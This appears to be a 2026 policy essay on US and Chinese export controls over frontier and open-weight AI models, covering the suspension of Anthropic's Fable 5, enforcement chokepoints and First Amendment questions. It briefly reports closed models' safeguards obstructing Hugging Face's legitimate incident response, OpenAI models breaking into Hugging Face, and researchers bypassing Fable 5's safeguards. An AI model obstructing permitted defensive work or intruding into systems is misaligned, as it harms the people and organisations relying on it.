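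US export controls are federal rules on which goods, services, technology and information may leave the country (Cremean, 2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can list an item, and exporters then need a licence to send it to certain countries. The Bureau can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

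The rules exclude most software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, for example by downloading it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion also makes practical sense, because a licence requirement achieves little when foreigners can already download the item. Weights posted on Hugging Face for anyone to use seem to fit the exclusion well.

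The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion for published material in its export regulations. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for model weights above a capability threshold would give officials a rule to enforce against a developer about to publish, but it would do little about copies already in circulation.

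In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models with public weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them online. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* partly attributes the exclusion to the kind of backlash that met SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that covered open models.

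The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". That left the control list with no entry for model weights, so Commerce used a letter when it wanted to restrict a model a year later.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, offered only to selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

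Sorting users by nationality would have been hard for Anthropic's customers as well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the order could also apply to internal tools and automated agents that send requests to a model in the background. A company would have to know the nationality of every employee whose work passed through such a tool.

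Anthropic later said that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to the problem in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had a stake in the dispute because it had just lost its main product.

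Commerce's standard seems to have been that somebody had found a way round the safeguards of a very capable model. It did not apply a capability threshold in any useful sense. Its letter gave no details of the security concern. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a specific group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and didn't identify any such use. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified cyber threshold, only ten days before the letter.

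Anthropic objected that this standard would stop almost every new frontier model, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass of its safeguards. The standard would be even less useful for open-weight models. All of them would fail it, including harmless ones, because users can train away their refusals.

Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. It could also offer Mythos 5 to American organisations again, and said it would work with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

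Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal shows how hard it was to sustain the order while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have contributed, but Anthropic's concessions explain the timing at least as well. The order worked as leverage because Anthropic still held the model and could make changes in return for the government lifting the order.

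The mistake, if it was one, deprived users of access for less than three weeks. In June, the government learned of a problem after launch and acted at once. But that procedure would not work for open weights, however fast officials move.

### GLM-5.2 and the foreign customers

On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call this the market's reply and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the letter could have affected at most the release date and the sales pitch, which promised a model that no border could cut off.

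AISI found GLM-5.2 months behind the best closed models, so it was not a replacement for Mythos 5 for an attacker. But a foreign company that had just lost access to Fable 5 mostly needed a model for ordinary work, and it could now download one that no government could withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect such customers' loss of trust to outlast the order.

William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, describes the same problem in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Controls that are too loose give adversaries useful technology, while overly strict ones lead buyers to find other suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. Reinsch lists encryption, night-vision equipment and communications satellites among earlier examples, and doubts there is a right answer. American suppliers face a greater risk when an order is sudden and unexplained, because customers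 can't tell which product will be restricted next.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the June order "unprecedented". Its legal basis was doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and answering a prompt is probably not one, according to Harvard Law Review, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. The Commerce Department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

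Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rules exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. An American company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

Giving someone the weights of an open-weight model probably counts as a release, since the weights are the technology itself, but the developer would rely on the exclusion for published software. The weights are not public until the developer posts them, so Commerce could send a letter the day before and argue that they still need a licence. The developer could argue that the exclusion protects the act of posting them. It would be unwise to leave that argument until a dangerous model is about to be released. Congress could settle it with a statute, or Commerce with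 an explicit exception.

### Where a restriction could take hold

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. If Khawam is right about chokepoints, enforcement would depend largely on which companies had to obey the ban.

| Who must comply | What the restriction reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
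| Developer, before release | Every future copy | Foreign developers, leaks and theft |
| Hosting site | The easiest download | Mirrors, file-sharing and foreign sites |
| Cloud provider | Large models on rented chips | Small models, private machines and foreign clouds |
| Business user | Companies that obey the law | Criminals and foreign users |
| Foreign developer, through a US blacklist | Its purchases and dealings with Americans | Weights it gives away |

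An order to the developer is the only restriction that can keep the weights private, and it fails if anyone else gets a copy. Just Security suggests limiting the riskiest models to vetted researchers. Meta tried something similar with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. To prevent a similar leak, researchers would have to work on machines that the developer controls.

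A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a banned file and use a digital fingerprint to block exact copies. But fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so the site would have to compare new uploads with the banned model more closely to find modified copies among hundreds of thousands of legitimate variants. Alibaba also runs a large hosting site, ModelScope, where an American order would be hard to enforce.

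Cloud companies are a better target for restrictions on very large models, because these models need many chips. A provider that sells access to a banned model knows it and can stop. A provider that rents out bare machines often can't see what its customers run, so it would have to check who they are or inspect their work, which many of them would resent. The legal basis is also uncertain because of the Commerce Department's position on cloud services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law might be a better basis for restricting foreign customers.

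Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a November 2026 Commerce rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, says the rule is meant to limit China's remote access to advanced computing. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train its next model, but it has no effect on someone who has already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and has the chips to run it.

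Rules for business users are the easiest to enforce, but they do the least to stop attackers and can even hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models. The models' safeguards hindered the work because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, recounts that Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren concludes that Washington shouldn't ban foreign open-weight models outright. A ban could exempt incident response, but a company under attack has little time to apply for permission.

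The remaining tool is to put the foreign developer on a sanctions or export-control list. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations" were possible responses to the alleged copying of American models. The Entity List requires a licence for exports to a listed company, so it can cut the company off from American chips and software. It doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading the company's open-weight models. Commerce added Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025, and the company still released GLM-5.2 seventeen months later.

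Financial sanctions go further because they can forbid Americans to deal with the company at all. But the statute behind most of them exempts trade in "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights qualify. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on separating American and Chinese AI would avoid that exemption by banning the import of Chinese models, including open ones. Unlike a capability threshold, it would also ban harmless models.

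### Whether weights are speech

The US government has tried to license the publication of software before. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a military technology and required an export licence to publish encryption programs on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 and found the licensing scheme unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

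Other courts were less clear. Philip Karn, an engineer, could freely export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence for a disk with the same code on it. A federal court in Washington sided with the government in 1996. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate what code does if the need is strong enough, and sent the case back to the lower court.

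These cases only partly help open-weight developers. Programmers read source code, but nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters that way, so the weights look more like a machine than a text. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is often part of publishing the research. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems wise, because otherwise a court could strike down the whole regime when officials needed it.

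Existing law gives a fair idea of what such protections require. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and prove its case there. The judges in Bernstein's case faulted the encryption rules for lacking such limits. Under similar rules for open weights, officials might have 30 days to test a model and would then have to persuade a judge that it exceeded the threshold. If no decision came in time, the developer could publish.

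A capability threshold would also help the government in court. Officials could argue that they were restricting a tool that can break into hospital computer systems, regardless of who publishes it or what they want to say. A ban on all open-weight models, or on all Chinese ones, would be harder to defend because it would cover so much that is harmless. But the NSA's threshold is classified, and a developer can't contest a test it has never seen. A judge could examine the test in private, and the government could give the developer a summary of the result. The June letter gave no details of the concern, so it probably wouldn't satisfy any such procedure.

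### Whether a ban stops only the law-abiding

Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans is nearly true of small models. On a one-gigabit-per-second connection, gpt-oss-20b takes about two minutes to download. It runs on a good laptop, so the user doesn't need a host or cloud company after that.

Restrictions on very large models may be easier to enforce because the models need so much hardware to run. Stored at four bits per parameter, a common compressed form, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Downloading them takes about three hours on the same connection, still far too quick for officials to stop. But just holding the weights in memory requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost $45 an hour at $2.50 per chip-hour. The ransomware gang in the hospital example could afford this, but unless it owned such a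 cluster, it would have to rent one from a company that might ask for identification.

MacCarthy replies that American law can reach the hosts and the large cloud companies, an argument that relies on this kind of dependence. The LameHug malware provides some evidence for it. The malware depended on Hugging Face's online service, so at least one attacker used an American company that could have refused. MacCarthy compares a ban on models to bans on guns and child sexual abuse images, which don't eliminate these things but make them harder to get.

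A ban most hinders amateurs who can't set up a large model themselves, and they may also gain the most from a model's help. Skilled criminals and foreign intelligence services would use a foreign cloud or buy their own chips. MacCarthy acknowledges this gap and says the real enforcement problem is companies and facilities outside American jurisdiction.

Such a partial ban is worthwhile only if it prevents at least as much harm as it costs legitimate users. In the earlier case, K3.1 Pro's release added $60 million of expected harm. Suppose a ban on hosting and renting, imposed after publication, costs legitimate users $50 million. Because they obey the ban, they bear the full cost however many criminals evade it. The ban must then prevent at least 50/60, or 83%, of the added harm, which seems unlikely. If closing the hospitals did ten times as much damage, the ban would need to prevent only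 50/600, or about 8%.

Peng's objection to a ban is therefore strong when a model adds a modest danger and much weaker when the danger is extreme. It is weaker still against an order to the developer before release, because that doesn't depend on criminals obeying the law. Officials could check their estimate by recording where investigators find banned models running. If nearly all were on foreign clouds or private machines, the ban would mostly burden legitimate users.

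### What China might agree to

A US order issued before release can't bind a Chinese developer, but a Chinese order can. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says the Chinese government can undoubtedly stop its companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. China already reviews models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that every public-facing AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. If the United States and China each controlled their own developers, their controls would cover nearly all the leading open-weight models.

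Beijing has reasons to keep releases open. Z.ai's product director told an interviewer in 2025 that the company needed to be open to get people to use its models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that China can't accumulate chips as the United States does, and that free releases partly make up for this by letting developers worldwide improve Chinese models. American chip controls may therefore make China less willing to restrict open weights.

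Some Chinese companies were already becoming less open for commercial reasons. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026) doubts that the state will spend the billions needed to keep subsidising open models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* expects a mix of open and closed models. A company that needs income from an expensive model may sell access to it and publish the weights of a weaker one, which would lengthen the capability lag without any agreement.

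Chinese authorities have also begun to consider limits. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the discussions partly to Chinese concern about American models such as Mythos.

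On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce issued draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting these technologies. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft rules as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

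Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that companies wanting to open-source AI technology would still get automatic licences almost as soon as they filed. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through a hosted service would not count as a technology export, the opposite of the position Commerce took in June, but installing the model on a foreign customer's own machines would. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of even K3.1 Pro, a model with strong hacking skills, in November.

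Even so, an automatic licence would give Beijing a record of what its companies were about to publish and a procedure it could later tighten. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with it. It is unclear whether a general model that can do both would fall into either category. If one did, China would have something close to a capability threshold for open weights before the United States did.

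The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that China wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. MacCarthy thinks an agreement could last if the shared interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", and points out that the United States and China already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. But as long as open-weight models remain exempt from American review, the United States would be asking China for a restriction it doesn't impose at home.

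A workable agreement might require each country to test its most capable open-weight models before release and withhold any that exceeded an agreed level of capability in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Either country could easily detect a prohibited release because the weights would be public, but by then nobody could undo it. The NSA is unlikely to share its classified benchmark with Beijing, so the two countries would have to build a separate test that both could see, perhaps with tasks that neither considers secret.

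An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger for now, since by Hedlin's count the two countries produced all but a few of 2025's significant models. Developers elsewhere could eventually publish equally capable ones. American officials would have good evidence that China was limiting releases if its best models remained available only as hosted services and the lag began to exceed the four to seven months AISI measured. If models like K3.1 Pro kept appearing for download on the old schedule, officials should assume the automatic licences were only a formality and prepare hospitals accordingly.
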